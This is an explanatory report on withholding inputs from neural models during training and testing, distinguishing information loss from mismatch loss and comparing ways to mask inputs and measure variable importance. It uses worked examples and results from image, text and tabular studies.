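# Hiding Inputs from Neural Models in Training and in Testing

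## What it means to hide information in training or in testing

A neural model is a program that learns a task by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match known answers. Researchers often want to know how a model performs without some of the information it normally receives, such as part of a photograph or the readings from one of a robot's sensors. They can withhold the information while the model learns, when they run it afterwards, or both, and the results can differ greatly.

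The best-known demonstration is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which used ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in a thousand categories. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on intact photographs named the right category 76.68% of the time. The researchers then replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels with the mean value of each colour channel. On these masked photographs, the classifier trained on intact images scored 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, while new copies trained from random weights on photographs masked in the same way averaged 63.53% over five runs.

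The score of 0.5% is therefore a poor measure of how much information the missing pixels held. A network trained on photographs with as many pixels removed could classify most of them from the remaining tenth. Hooker and colleagues based remove and retrain, a test of explanation methods, on this comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, still counts it among the more defensible tests, although retraining takes so much computation that the test has been used only on a small scale.

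### Inputs, masks and the two stages

An input is everything a model receives for one example, or any part of it that someone might remove. A single part, such as one pixel, one word or one spreadsheet column, is also called a feature. Features often come in groups from a common source, such as all the pixels of a photograph or all the readings of one sensor. Such a group is an information channel, which research papers usually call a "modality".

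A mask marks which parts of an input to hide, and applying it produces a masked input. Most networks require a number in every slot, so the hidden parts have to be replaced with something. The replacement can be zero, the mean, a plausible value drawn at random, or a special symbol reserved for this purpose (a mask token).

A model's weights change during training and stay fixed during testing, when the model runs on examples it was not trained on. Test-time hiding masks information only when an already trained model runs. Train-time hiding withholds information during training, whether or not the model receives it later. A full-input model is one trained with every input present.

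In this report, "hiding" means withholding information from a model. Steganography, the concealment of messages inside a text, an image or a model's output, is a different subject. Many papers use "ablation" for removing an input, but the word also covers removing a component of the model, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

### Distribution shift

Machine learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, that is, the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and hiding inputs at test time creates one deliberately. A photograph with nine tenths of its pixels replaced with one flat colour resembles nothing in ImageNet, and ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier that the flat colour means "no information". As Hooker and colleagues point out, a replacement value is uninformative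 only to a model that has learned to treat it that way.

A little notation makes the problem exact. Write *y* for the answer, *v* for the visible part of the input and *h* for the hidden part. The best prediction from the visible part alone is

p(y | v) = Σₕ p(y | v, h) · p(h | v).

The prediction from the visible part alone, p(y | v), is the average of the predictions for every value the hidden part might have had, weighted by how likely each value is given the visible part. A full-input model that is given a replacement value *r* instead estimates p(y | v, h = r), the prediction for a case in which the hidden part really was *r*. If *r* never occurred in training, the output is an extrapolation and may be a poor estimate even of that.

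*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) encounters this problem with sequence models, which predict the next item from the items before it. Its method needs predictions from histories with some past observations masked. Ordinary training includes no mask tokens, so the model's predictions from masked histories are not guaranteed to match the weighted average above. If observations are masked at random during training, the model can learn that average.

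Shifts of this kind also happen by accident. A hospital may change its record-keeping rules, so that a value clerks used to enter is now often missing, although the patients are much the same. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) studied this situation mathematically in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. If the records flag which values are missing, the problem reduces to a familiar kind of shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. Without flags, the best linear predictor for the old records can do arbitrarily worse on the new ones than always predicting the mean, even when values go missing purely at random.

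### The four conditions

Information can be present or absent at each of the two stages, which gives four conditions. Their names put training before testing.

| Condition | In training | In testing | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown/shown | present | present | A student practises with a calculator and has it in the exam |
| shown/hidden | present | absent | A student practises with a calculator and must sit the exam without it |
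| hidden/hidden | absent | absent | A student practises without a calculator and sits the exam without it |
| hidden/shown | absent | present | A student practises without a calculator and finds one on the exam desk |

Something close to the exam example has happened to real students. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment, with nearly a thousand participants, that gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. With a plain chat interface, grades on the practice problems rose by 48%. Without the tool, the same students later scored 17% below students who had never had it. Comparing them with students who never had access separates the harm to learning from the ordinary loss of a helpful tool, which a comparison with only their own assisted scores could not do.

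The same separation divides the total drop in performance, when a model trained on full inputs is tested with part of its input hidden, into two parts. The information loss is the difference between shown/shown and hidden/hidden, which remains even when a model is trained for the masked input. The mismatch loss is the further difference between hidden/hidden and shown/hidden, which arises because the model was not trained for the masked input. In the ImageNet experiment, the information loss was 13.15 percentage points and the mismatch loss was 63.03, so mismatch accounted for more than four fifths of the drop.

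That experiment was extreme, and recent results from removing whole channels vary more. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of images from models that classify pairs of text and image, covering every condition except hidden/shown in 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. In 26 of them, shown/shown scored best, hidden/hidden second and shown/hidden last; in the other, the top two tied. The widest gap was on SNLI-VE, where the model judges whether a sentence agrees with a picture. One model there had an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 86.64 with both channels, but 66.35 when its image was removed. A text-only model scored 81.85. On a set of chest X-rays with their reports, a related model lost much less, and most of that loss came from the missing information.

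The count is slightly weaker evidence of a regular order than it seems, because on Hateful Memes, another of the datasets, several of the differences between hidden/hidden and shown/hidden are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. For the text-only versions of some models, "hidden in training" also means only that images were hidden while the model learned the task, since these models start from OpenCLIP, whose text encoder had already been trained alongside images.

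Removing an input at test time can also do less harm than training without it. *MultiModal Action Conditioned Video Generation* (2025) describes a model that predicts the next frames of a video from a person's hand pose, hand force, body pose and muscle activity. Its mean squared error was 0.110 with every sensor. Removing one sensor at test time raised the error to between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on the sensor, whereas models trained without that sensor had errors between 0.121 and 0.138. The paper credits a design that lets one sensor substitute for another.

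| What the researchers hid | shown/shown | hidden/hidden | shown/hidden | Information loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 76.68 | 63.53 | 0.5 | 13.15 | 63.03 |
| Image, SNLI-VE, cross-attention model (F1) | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| Image, chest X-rays, concatenation model (F1) | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 | 4.47 | 1.24 |
| Hand pose, video prediction (error, lower is better) | 0.110 | 0.138 | 0.111 | 0.028 | −0.027 |

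A negative mismatch loss arises when the particular training procedure behind the hidden/hidden score does badly, which also makes the information loss look larger than it is. Here the full-input model reached an error of 0.111 with exactly the same inputs as the retrained model, so removing the hand pose need not raise the error by more than 0.001. A retrained model's performance is therefore only a lower bound on what is attainable without the hidden input.

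Hiding an input in training but showing it in testing (hidden/shown) gets the least attention, partly because it is often impossible: a model built without a slot for an input cannot receive it later. Masking makes the test possible by leaving the slot in place. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) runs this test in causal inference, using a text encoder (a network that turns a document into a list of numbers) trained on partly masked text. Testing on the full text gave a lower error than testing on masked text in three cases out of four. In the two cases with a continuous outcome, the errors were 0.0195 for full text against 0.0637 for masked text, and 0.0442 against 0.1211. In the one case where masked text did better, its error was 0.0053, against 0.0115 for full text. The paper's explanation is that an encoder trained on text with mask tokens becomes sensitive to their presence and number. Matching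 test data to training data is therefore a sensible default, but it does not always produce the best score.

### What the data hold, what a model uses, and what it could do without

People who report that an input "matters" may mean any of three things. House prices are a good example, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses them too. Floor area and the number of rooms carry much of the same information, while the neighbourhood adds information that neither contains.

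Floor area holds information about the price whether or not anyone has trained a model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define the predictive value of a set of inputs *S* as

v(S) = R*(∅) − R*(S),

where R*(S) is the lowest average error that any predictor could reach from *S*, and R*(∅) is the error of the best constant guess. For floor area alone this value will be high, since large houses tend to cost more.

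A trained model's reliance on an input is how far its output depends on that input. Two equally accurate models may rely on different inputs, one deriving its prices mainly from floor area and the other mainly from the number of rooms. Hiding the floor area at test time then makes the first model's predictions much worse but hardly changes the second's. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure reliance by exchanging the values of one input between examples, so that each value stays realistic but no longer has any connection with the answer. They divide the model's average error after the exchange by its average error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled.

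Even this careful procedure can cause a distribution shift by producing inputs unlike the training data, such as a ten-room house with the floor area of a studio flat. Measuring a model's reliance on an input by removing it always carries some risk of missingness bias, a systematic distortion of the outputs caused by how the input was removed.

How well a model could learn to do without an input depends on the other inputs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define an input's conditional importance as the predictive value of all the inputs minus the value of all the inputs except that one. Floor area may have little conditional importance, because a model trained without it can get much of the same information from the number of rooms. Researchers usually estimate conditional importance by training one model with the input and another without it, then comparing their errors. Fisher and colleagues warn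 that this comparison does not measure how much either model relies on the input.

These quantities can differ completely. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the answer is the product of two independent random inputs, Z and W, plus noise, and a third input, Q, is an imperfect copy of Z. Each input on its own has a predictive value of zero, because the average of the product is the same whatever value one factor takes. Yet W has a conditional importance of 1, which is the whole predictable part of the answer. If the correlation between Z and Q is 0.9, the conditional importance of Z is only 0.19, because Q provides most of the same information. A model may still rely entirely on Z and fail without it.

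Examining one trained model therefore cannot show whether an input is dispensable. Fisher and colleagues propose considering every model of a given type that predicts nearly as well as a chosen reference model, and reporting the lowest and highest reliance on the input among them. If the lowest is large, every good model of that type relies on the input. If the highest is small, anyone building such a model can drop the input with little loss of accuracy. When they wrote, computing this range for neural networks was still an open problem.

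## Which comparison answers which question

Suppose a clinic predicts a disease from several blood markers, one of which is expensive to measure. The clinic may want to know whether its model uses that marker, whether good predictions require it, whether the current model will keep working if the laboratory stops supplying it, or whether a new model could learn to do without it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case and warns that an importance score can reveal at most one kind of association between an input and the answer. Each question therefore needs its own comparison. In the table, X stands for the input in question.

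| Question | Comparison | Failure on unfamiliar masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model use X? | shown/shown with shown/hidden, using realistic replacement values | An artefact to remove |
| Does the task need X? | shown/shown with hidden/hidden | Retraining removes it |
| Will the deployed system survive losing X? | shown/shown with shown/hidden, using whatever value the real fault would produce | The thing to measure |
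| Could a model learn to do without X? | hidden/hidden with the score the user requires | Retraining removes it |

Whether a model uses X depends on that model's weights, so the test should be run on the model itself and not on a retrained one. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They say that retraining shows what a new model could learn, while running the deployed model on masked inputs shows what it uses. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) also note in *Explaining by Removing* that when researchers train a separate model for each set of inputs, the predictions no longer come from the original model.

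Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset that shows how much the answers can differ. Each example had 16 inputs, all containing the same random disturbance at different strengths, but only four also contained a signal about the correct output. The twelve inputs without that signal were removed first. A least-squares model lost accuracy quickly without retraining, while retrained models lost none until 75% of the inputs were gone. Hooker and colleagues treat the early loss as misleading, and it is misleading about the task, since the other four inputs were enough. But the original model probably did use the twelve, because least squares can estimate the shared disturbance from them and subtract it.

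The reverse mistake is to judge a claim about one model by retraining. Suppose an explanation method correctly identifies the pixels a classifier uses, and researchers remove those pixels and train a new classifier. If the images also contain useful pixels that the original classifier ignored, the new one can learn from them and score well, which makes the correct explanation look wrong. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this leftover information accounts for much of the poor performance of popular explanation methods under remove and retrain.

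Finding out whether the task needs X, or whether a model could learn to do without it, requires retraining a model without X. A good score proves that a model can do without X, but a bad score does not prove that the task needs X, because the score is only a lower bound on how well a model could do without it.

### A worked example with two inputs

Let X1 and X2 be standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9, and let Y = X1 + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1. Least squares finds the weights that minimize the average squared error. With plenty of data, it gives X1 a weight of 1 and X2 a weight of 0, leaving an error of 0.10, all of it from the noise.

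Now hide X1 by setting it to zero. The model predicts 0 for every case, so its error is the whole variance of Y, 1.10. A model retrained on X2 alone predicts 0.9·X2. Its error is the noise plus the part of X1 that X2 does not determine:

0.10 + (1 − 0.9²) = 0.29.

The total rise of 1.00 therefore divides into an information loss of 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.19 and a mismatch loss of 1.10 − 0.29 = 0.81.

The user can also remove the mismatch without retraining, by filling in X1 with its expected value given X2, which is 0.9·X2. The original model then has an error of 0.29 too. The match is exact because the model is linear. For other models, the prediction at the average value of a hidden input generally differs from the average of the predictions.

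| Treatment of X1 | Squared error | Information loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.10 | – | – |
| Absent, model retrained on X2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | – |
| Replaced with 0.9·X2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Replaced with a random draw from cases with the same X2 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Replaced with zero | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Exchanged between examples at random | 2.10 | 0.19 | 1.81 |

The last row raises the error more than a plain zero does because a random value adds its own variance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general pattern for least squares. If β is the weight on an input, shuffling its values among examples raises the average squared error by 2β² times the input's variance. Removing the input and retraining raises it by β² times the part of that variance the other inputs don't explain. Drawing values that fit the other inputs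 raises it by twice as much as retraining does.

*Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024) gives the information loss for any two correlated inputs of equal variance σ² as β²(1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation. Replacing the input with its mean produces a total loss of β²σ², so the mismatch loss is a fraction ρ² of the total. This fraction is zero when the inputs are uncorrelated and almost one when they are near copies. Sun and Raskutti checked this on 5,000 simulated examples with six inputs, using both neural networks and boosted decision trees. As the correlation rose, filling in the mean increasingly overstated the input's importance, while brief retraining stayed accurate.

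The example also gives a different answer to each of the clinic's questions. The model uses X1 but not X2. Replacing X2 never changes an output, even though X2 alone could explain 0.81 of the 1.10 variance in Y. The best predictions require X1, but leaving it out adds only 0.19 to the lowest achievable error. If a deployed system's X1 sensor fails and sends zeros, the error is 1.10. A new model can do without X1 if its users can accept an error of 0.29.

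Mismatch makes up about four fifths of the drop here, much as it did for the masked ImageNet photographs, but the cause is different. Those photographs were unlike the classifier's training data, whereas zero is an ordinary value for X1. The linear model's prediction is exactly right when X1 really is zero, and the error comes from entering zero when X1 has some other value.

### When a failure is an artefact

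A model's error can rise even when the input it loses holds no information about the target. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which X1 and X2 are identical and unrelated to Y, and every variable has variance 1. The model predicts X1 − X2. On real data the two terms always cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1. If X1 is shuffled between examples, the error rises to 3. If a broken sensor sends zeros for X1, the error is 2.

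These increases are not good evidence that the model uses X1, at least if "use" means affecting predictions on cases that can occur. A replacement that preserves the link between the inputs would copy X2, leaving the error at 1. But for someone deciding whether the system can work with a broken sensor, the same increases are a real danger, and a more realistic replacement would hide them. The test should use zeros if the broken sensor will send zeros, or the last valid reading if the software will repeat it.

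This can also happen in a trained model. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on 7,000 simulated examples in which two inputs were nearly identical and irrelevant to the answer. The model explained more than 99% of the variance in test data, but it contained the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, so exchanging either input's values made that input look important.

Flexible models add a further distortion, because their outputs can be erratic far from the training data. Hooker and Mentch simulated an answer that depended on ten inputs with known weights. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those five were correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, exchanging values in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. In linear models, it gave the correct order. Retraining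 the models instead lowered the importance of the two correlated inputs, because each could partly stand in for the other.

Hooker and Mentch found a similar disagreement in real records of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values in a finished random forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Presumably season and month supply much of the same information. A planner who wants to stop measuring temperature should go by the second result, though it doesn't show that the existing forest ignores temperature.

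How to define "use" remains partly a choice. Aghilar and colleagues point out that the distribution from which an analyst draws replacement values defines what is measured. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) makes a similar point about exchanging an input's values and excluding the input. When inputs are correlated, the two methods measure different quantities, and it may be debatable which is better for a given scientific purpose. Analysts should therefore always report the replacement rule with the result.

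### Identical inputs

Now let X2 be an exact copy of X1, with Y = X1 + noise as in the worked example. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict equally well. Many training procedures add a light penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among these pairs, that sum is smallest when both weights are 0.5, so each copy contributes half of the prediction.

Setting X1 to zero halves every prediction and raises the error from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.5² = 0.35. No information is lost, because X2 holds everything that X1 held, and a model retrained on X2 alone returns to an error of 0.10. The whole increase of 0.25 is therefore mismatch loss. If training had instead produced weights of 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, hiding X1 would have raised the error by 1.00, and hiding X2 would not have changed it.

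Hiding one input at a time is also a poor measure of how much a pair matters. In the evenly weighted model, the error increases from hiding each input alone add up to 0.50, but hiding both raises the error by 1.00. Retraining is no better if only one input is dropped at a time, since the information loss is then zero for each. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated inputs in pairs and retraining, which they call the most reliable check they know. In the clinic, two markers that track the same process could each look unnecessary, and dropping both for that reason could ruin the predictions.

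### Why the split depends on the learner and the amount of data

The worked example assumed a learner that finds the best possible weights. Real learners fall short, and Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, divide the shortfall into three parts: the model type may be unable to represent the best predictor, the training set is finite, and training itself involves chance, for example in the starting weights. They call the total the excess risk. If it differs between the model with X and the model without X, the difference goes straight into the measured result:

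measured information loss = true information loss + (excess risk without X − excess risk with X).

The model type alone can change the result completely. In the earlier example, where the answer is the product of two inputs, a linear model does no better than a constant guess, so its measured information loss is zero for either input.

The amount of training data can change the sign of the measured loss. For least squares without a constant term and with normally distributed inputs, the expected test error is s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), where *p* is the number of inputs, *n* is the number of training examples, and s² is the error of the best possible weights. If the correlation in the worked example is 0.99, the true information loss is only 0.02. With 100 training examples, the measured loss averages 0.019. With eight, it is practically zero, because including X1 reduces the error only about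 as much as estimating another weight increases it. With five, it averages −0.04, so the model without X1 does better.

A mismatch loss also depends on the learner, as the identical inputs show. A statement such as "the information loss is 13 points" therefore describes the loss for a particular architecture, training procedure and dataset, and the figure can change if any of these changes.

### Making the comparison fair

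Researchers should repeat training from different random starting points, so that they don't mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of hiding. Hooker and colleagues trained five ImageNet networks on masked photographs, and the networks' scores had a spread of only 0.13 points, compared with an information loss of 13.15 points. Many effects are much smaller than that loss, and one run per condition is not enough to establish them.

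The repeated runs can also make the estimate more accurate. Paillard and colleagues compare averaging the separate models' importance scores with averaging their predictions and then measuring importance on the combined model. Averaging the scores reduces random variation but not the excess risk of the individual models. Averaging the predictions also reduces the excess risk, for the common error measures. This favours combined models for questions about the task. An organisation that runs a single network should still test that network, because a combination of ten may use its inputs differently.

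The models with and without X should be trained on the same examples for the same number of steps, with the same number of attempts at tuning. Otherwise the difference between them partly reflects how much each was trained and tuned. Their best settings may differ, though, since a learning rate tuned for full inputs may work badly for masked ones. Hooker and Mentch mention shuffling the values of X between examples before retraining, instead of deleting X, as another way to keep the comparison even. The new model then has as many inputs as the old one, but X is useless to it.

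Both models also need testing on examples that neither saw in training. Ewald and colleagues cite evidence that pure noise can look important when researchers measure importance on the training data. They add that a confidence interval from a single split of the data applies only to models trained on that training set, whereas refitting on several splits supports a claim about the learning procedure. The usual intervals are unreliable when the information loss is close to zero, and Sun and Raskutti advise using different data for the two models in that case.

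### Reducing the cost of retraining

Testing a hundred inputs one at a time by retraining requires at least a hundred new models, and more if each training run is repeated. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified image datasets and trained five networks from random weights for each setting.

Sun and Raskutti reduce the computation by starting from the trained full-input model instead of random weights. They replace X with its mean in every training example, continue training, and stop when the error on a separate validation set stops improving. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a single training step from the full model's weights gave nearly the same results as full retraining, five times faster. X has not strictly been hidden from such a model throughout training, because its starting weights come from complete inputs. Its score still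 fairly shows how well a model can do when it is used without X.

Cai and colleagues go further and retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a class. They also use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes through it, which makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. Freezing the other layers also makes it harder for the network to start using information it previously ignored. The method is therefore better for finding out what information the original model uses than what the task needs.

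Some networks don't need retraining for this purpose. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and can leave some out. The researchers trained a second copy of each network with half the patches missing, then checked whether the copies reacted to masked images differently from the originals. They concluded that retraining matters for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 but is unnecessary for vision transformers, so analysts can examine the original transformer directly.

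### When only an interface is available

Many users can send inputs to a commercial model and read its outputs, but cannot change its weights. They can still test whether the system works without X by sending the masked inputs that the real fault would produce. They cannot measure how much of the drop in performance retraining that model would recover. They can estimate how much the task depends on X by training a smaller model of their own with and without it. But subtracting the smaller model's information loss from the commercial model's total drop would not give a proper mismatch loss, because the two figures come from different models.

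Running the commercial model with many realistic replacement values for X and averaging the results can show whether it uses X. According to a bound given by Aghilar and colleagues, 738 calls, each with an independent replacement, are enough to estimate the average error for one masked example to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if the error measure lies between 0 and 1. Averages over a whole test set need far fewer calls per example.

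If the interface also returns a raw score for every class, users can correct the outputs without changing the model. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) collect the scores *z* for masked inputs and fit a correction *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. They choose *W* and *b* to make the corrected prediction for a masked input match the model's prediction for the complete input as closely as possible.

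Their measure of missingness bias is the difference between how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and on complete ones. On medical images, text and tables, the correction often reduced this bias more than retraining did, without harming accuracy, although retraining did better on brain scans. Matching class frequencies is a limited goal, since a model could predict every class in the right proportion and still assign the classes to the wrong patients. A test that uses the correction also doesn't test the deployed system unless the operator installs the correction there too. The correction needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial language models do not return.

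## Removing an input from a model that is already trained

To test a trained model without part of its input, a researcher has to choose what to replace that part with. The choice can change the result completely, because ordinary training does not determine how a model responds to masked inputs.

### Why training leaves the output open

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs match the answers on the training examples. If a function *f* matches them perfectly, so does *f* + *g*, where *g* is any function that equals zero on every training example and takes arbitrary values elsewhere. If no training example resembles the visible part *v* combined with the replacement value *r*, the data don't favor any one value of *f*(*v*, *r*) over another. The output there depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training settings.

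*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example with BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Hiding the word always leaves a lone mask token, so a word's importance is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token. But the mask token never occurred in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it has little to do with what the model learned about sentiment. A second copy, trained from a different random seed, could give the same words different scores.

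Hooker and colleagues had objected that nobody can tell whether a drop in performance on masked inputs comes from distribution shift or from missing information. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one particular model, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change in output. They see the problem in how people interpret importance scores. People expect a score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs it also reflects the random seed.

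A direct way to expose the problem is to fill an entire image with the replacement. The classifier should then score every class nearly equally, since the image contains no object. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Back to the Baseline*, and the classifier confidently predicted particular classes for most of the replacements.

### What to put in the gap

Covert and colleagues require that the result of removing an input not change when the hidden value changes. The table lists the common methods, with *v* for the visible part, *h* for the hidden part and h′ for a substitute.

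| Method | Output used | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (zero, black, mean) | f(v, r) | The model treats *r* as no evidence |
| Blur or noise | f(v, distorted h) | The distortion destroys everything the model used |
| Mask token | f(v, mask token) | The model has learned what the token means |
| Dropping tokens | f(v) | The model copes with shorter inputs |
| Independent sampling | average of f(v, h′), with h′ drawn from p(h) | The hidden part is unrelated to the visible part |
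| Conditional sampling | average of f(v, h′), with h′ drawn from p(h \| v) | Someone can estimate p(h \| v) well |
| Generated infill | f(v, h′), with one h′ from a generator | The generated content is realistic and neutral |

The constant used to replace a removed input is usually zero, which is black in an image. Many objects are also black, so blacking out a pair of dark sunglasses leaves a dark shape much like the original. The mean avoids extreme values, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the mean ImageNet picture is a uniform grey, unlike a typical photograph. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons of replacement values, including one that found zero unreliable and the mean better, and another that found no best choice among zero, noise and blur.

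**Blur and noise.** A photograph with a blurred region is closer to the training data than one with a blacked-out region, but blurring breaks the requirement above because the blurred region still depends on what was there. Covert and colleagues give the example of mountains, which are large enough to remain recognizable after blurring. A model that still works on blurred images may therefore appear not to use an object it relies on heavily.

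Noise can also change which input looks important, even in a linear model. Take f = A + 3B, with A = 0.9 and B = 0.1. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 0.9, and setting B to zero lowers it by 0.3, so A looks more important. Adding noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5 on average for A and by 1.5 for B, so B looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove that the explanation method that scores best on a linear model depends on the replacement for this reason.

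They also compared common replacements on ImageNet classifiers and found that those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data. Their own alternative is an image optimised so that the numbers entering the network's last layer are all zero. It did better on both counts, but a separate image has to be optimised for each network. The whole image produces zeros, but a piece of it placed next to part of a real photograph may not.

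**Mask tokens and dropped tokens.** There are several ways to remove a token (a word or piece of a word) from a text model's input. Hase and colleagues compared five on BERT and its successor RoBERTa, using ten random seeds, two classification tasks and random removal of 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. The two best methods were substituting the mask token and setting the attention mask, which makes the rest of the network ignore a token but keeps its place in the sequence. Replacing the token's internal numbers with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token did. Deleting tokens, which moves the remaining words closer together, gave accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than the attention mask did. All the methods hid the same words, so missing information cannot explain these differences.

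BERT can probably handle mask tokens because it was originally trained to fill them in. A way to mark values as missing is less useful if the model never learned what it means. Sridhar and colleagues tested boosted decision trees that accept blank entries. On one medical dataset, leaving entries blank produced about twice as much missingness bias as filling them in with the mean.

Independent sampling replaces hidden inputs with values drawn from other examples, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a ten-room house with a studio's floor area. If a test hides a patient's height and weight, taking both from one other patient keeps them compatible with each other but perhaps not with the patient's age. If they come from two different patients, the height and weight may not match each other either. Drawing values evenly across the whole range makes extreme values as common as ordinary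 ones.

Some software that appears to sample replacement values does not fully remove the input. LIME, a popular method, explains a prediction by switching parts of the input off at random and fitting a simple linear model to the results. For a category in a spreadsheet, it draws the replacement from the values other than the original, so "removing" a yes from a yes-or-no column always produces a no.

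**Conditional sampling** averages the model's predictions over values of the hidden part that fit the visible part. Covert and colleagues find it to be the only method consistent with the rules of probability. If the model is accurate, the average equals p(y | v), the best prediction from the visible part. The method needs a second model to propose the hidden values. In the comparison of text methods, it was often more than ten points worse than the best alternative. The better methods used the same visible words, so its averages cannot have been close to the best prediction. This may be because, with 80% of a sentence hidden, the second model has to generate most of the text.

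Filling the hidden region with one plausible completion takes less computation than averaging over several, and image generators now produce convincing completions. But they can put the hidden evidence back. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the snow is hidden, the generator paints snow again, and the prediction hardly changes. If the dog is hidden, the generator may fill its place with more snow and strengthen the prediction.

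Whether restoring the snow is a mistake depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the rest of the picture implies snow, hiding the snow removes little information, and an unchanged prediction correctly reflects that. But the same result is badly misleading as a test of whether the classifier uses snow.

### Crosswords and mazes

The term *missingness bias* comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the 2022 study that compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size. The researchers removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs by blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer. The remaining tokens kept their original position information.

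As the black squares spread, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These classes describe the mask rather than the photograph, since a photograph covered in black squares does look like a crossword. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's wrong answers were largely unrelated to the subject. The transformer kept its original answer much longer, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the subject. For one photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet's answers under different masks were crossword, jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling, while the transformer's were flatworm and sea slug.

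This made LIME's explanations of the ResNet almost useless. The researchers produced explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the regions that each ranked highest. The ResNet's explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones would. The researchers then removed the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the prediction changed. The ResNet's own explanations did no better than random rankings, because removing almost any region changed the prediction. When they ran the same test on the transformer, its own explanations did best, as they should.

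Retraining with half the squares missing changed the ResNet far more than the transformer. It also made LIME's explanations of the ResNet distinguishable from random ones. The transformer was also much less affected than the ResNet when the researchers blacked out squares, so its advantage did not come only from dropping tokens.

Convolutional networks do not always fail in this way. The ResNet in the 2022 comparison was trained on photographs that were only cropped and flipped. Some later training recipes also cover parts of the photographs with grey. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that a ResNet-50 trained with one of these recipes was far more accurate on masked images. They averaged accuracy over all levels of masking, from an intact image to a fully hidden one. With randomly placed black squares, the average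 was 18% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 65% for one trained with the newer recipe.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid, so it cannot simply skip a square. Balasubramanian and Feizi found a way to approximate skipping without retraining, which they call layer masking. It carries the mask through the network together with the image:

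1. Before each filter is applied, set the hidden positions to zero. Then fill a border just inside the hidden area with the average of the neighbouring visible values, working inwards until the border is as wide as the filter.
2. Apply the filter as usual.
3. Update the mask, counting a position in the result as visible if any of the positions that fed into it was visible.
4. Repeat this at every layer, and at the end average only over the visible positions.

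The border matters because many filters respond strongly to sharp edges, and a sudden drop to zero creates a false edge. Across several mask patterns, average accuracy was 0.56 with the full method and 0.45 when the border contained zeros. Plain grey fill scored 0.44, so almost all of the full method's gain over grey fill depended on the border.
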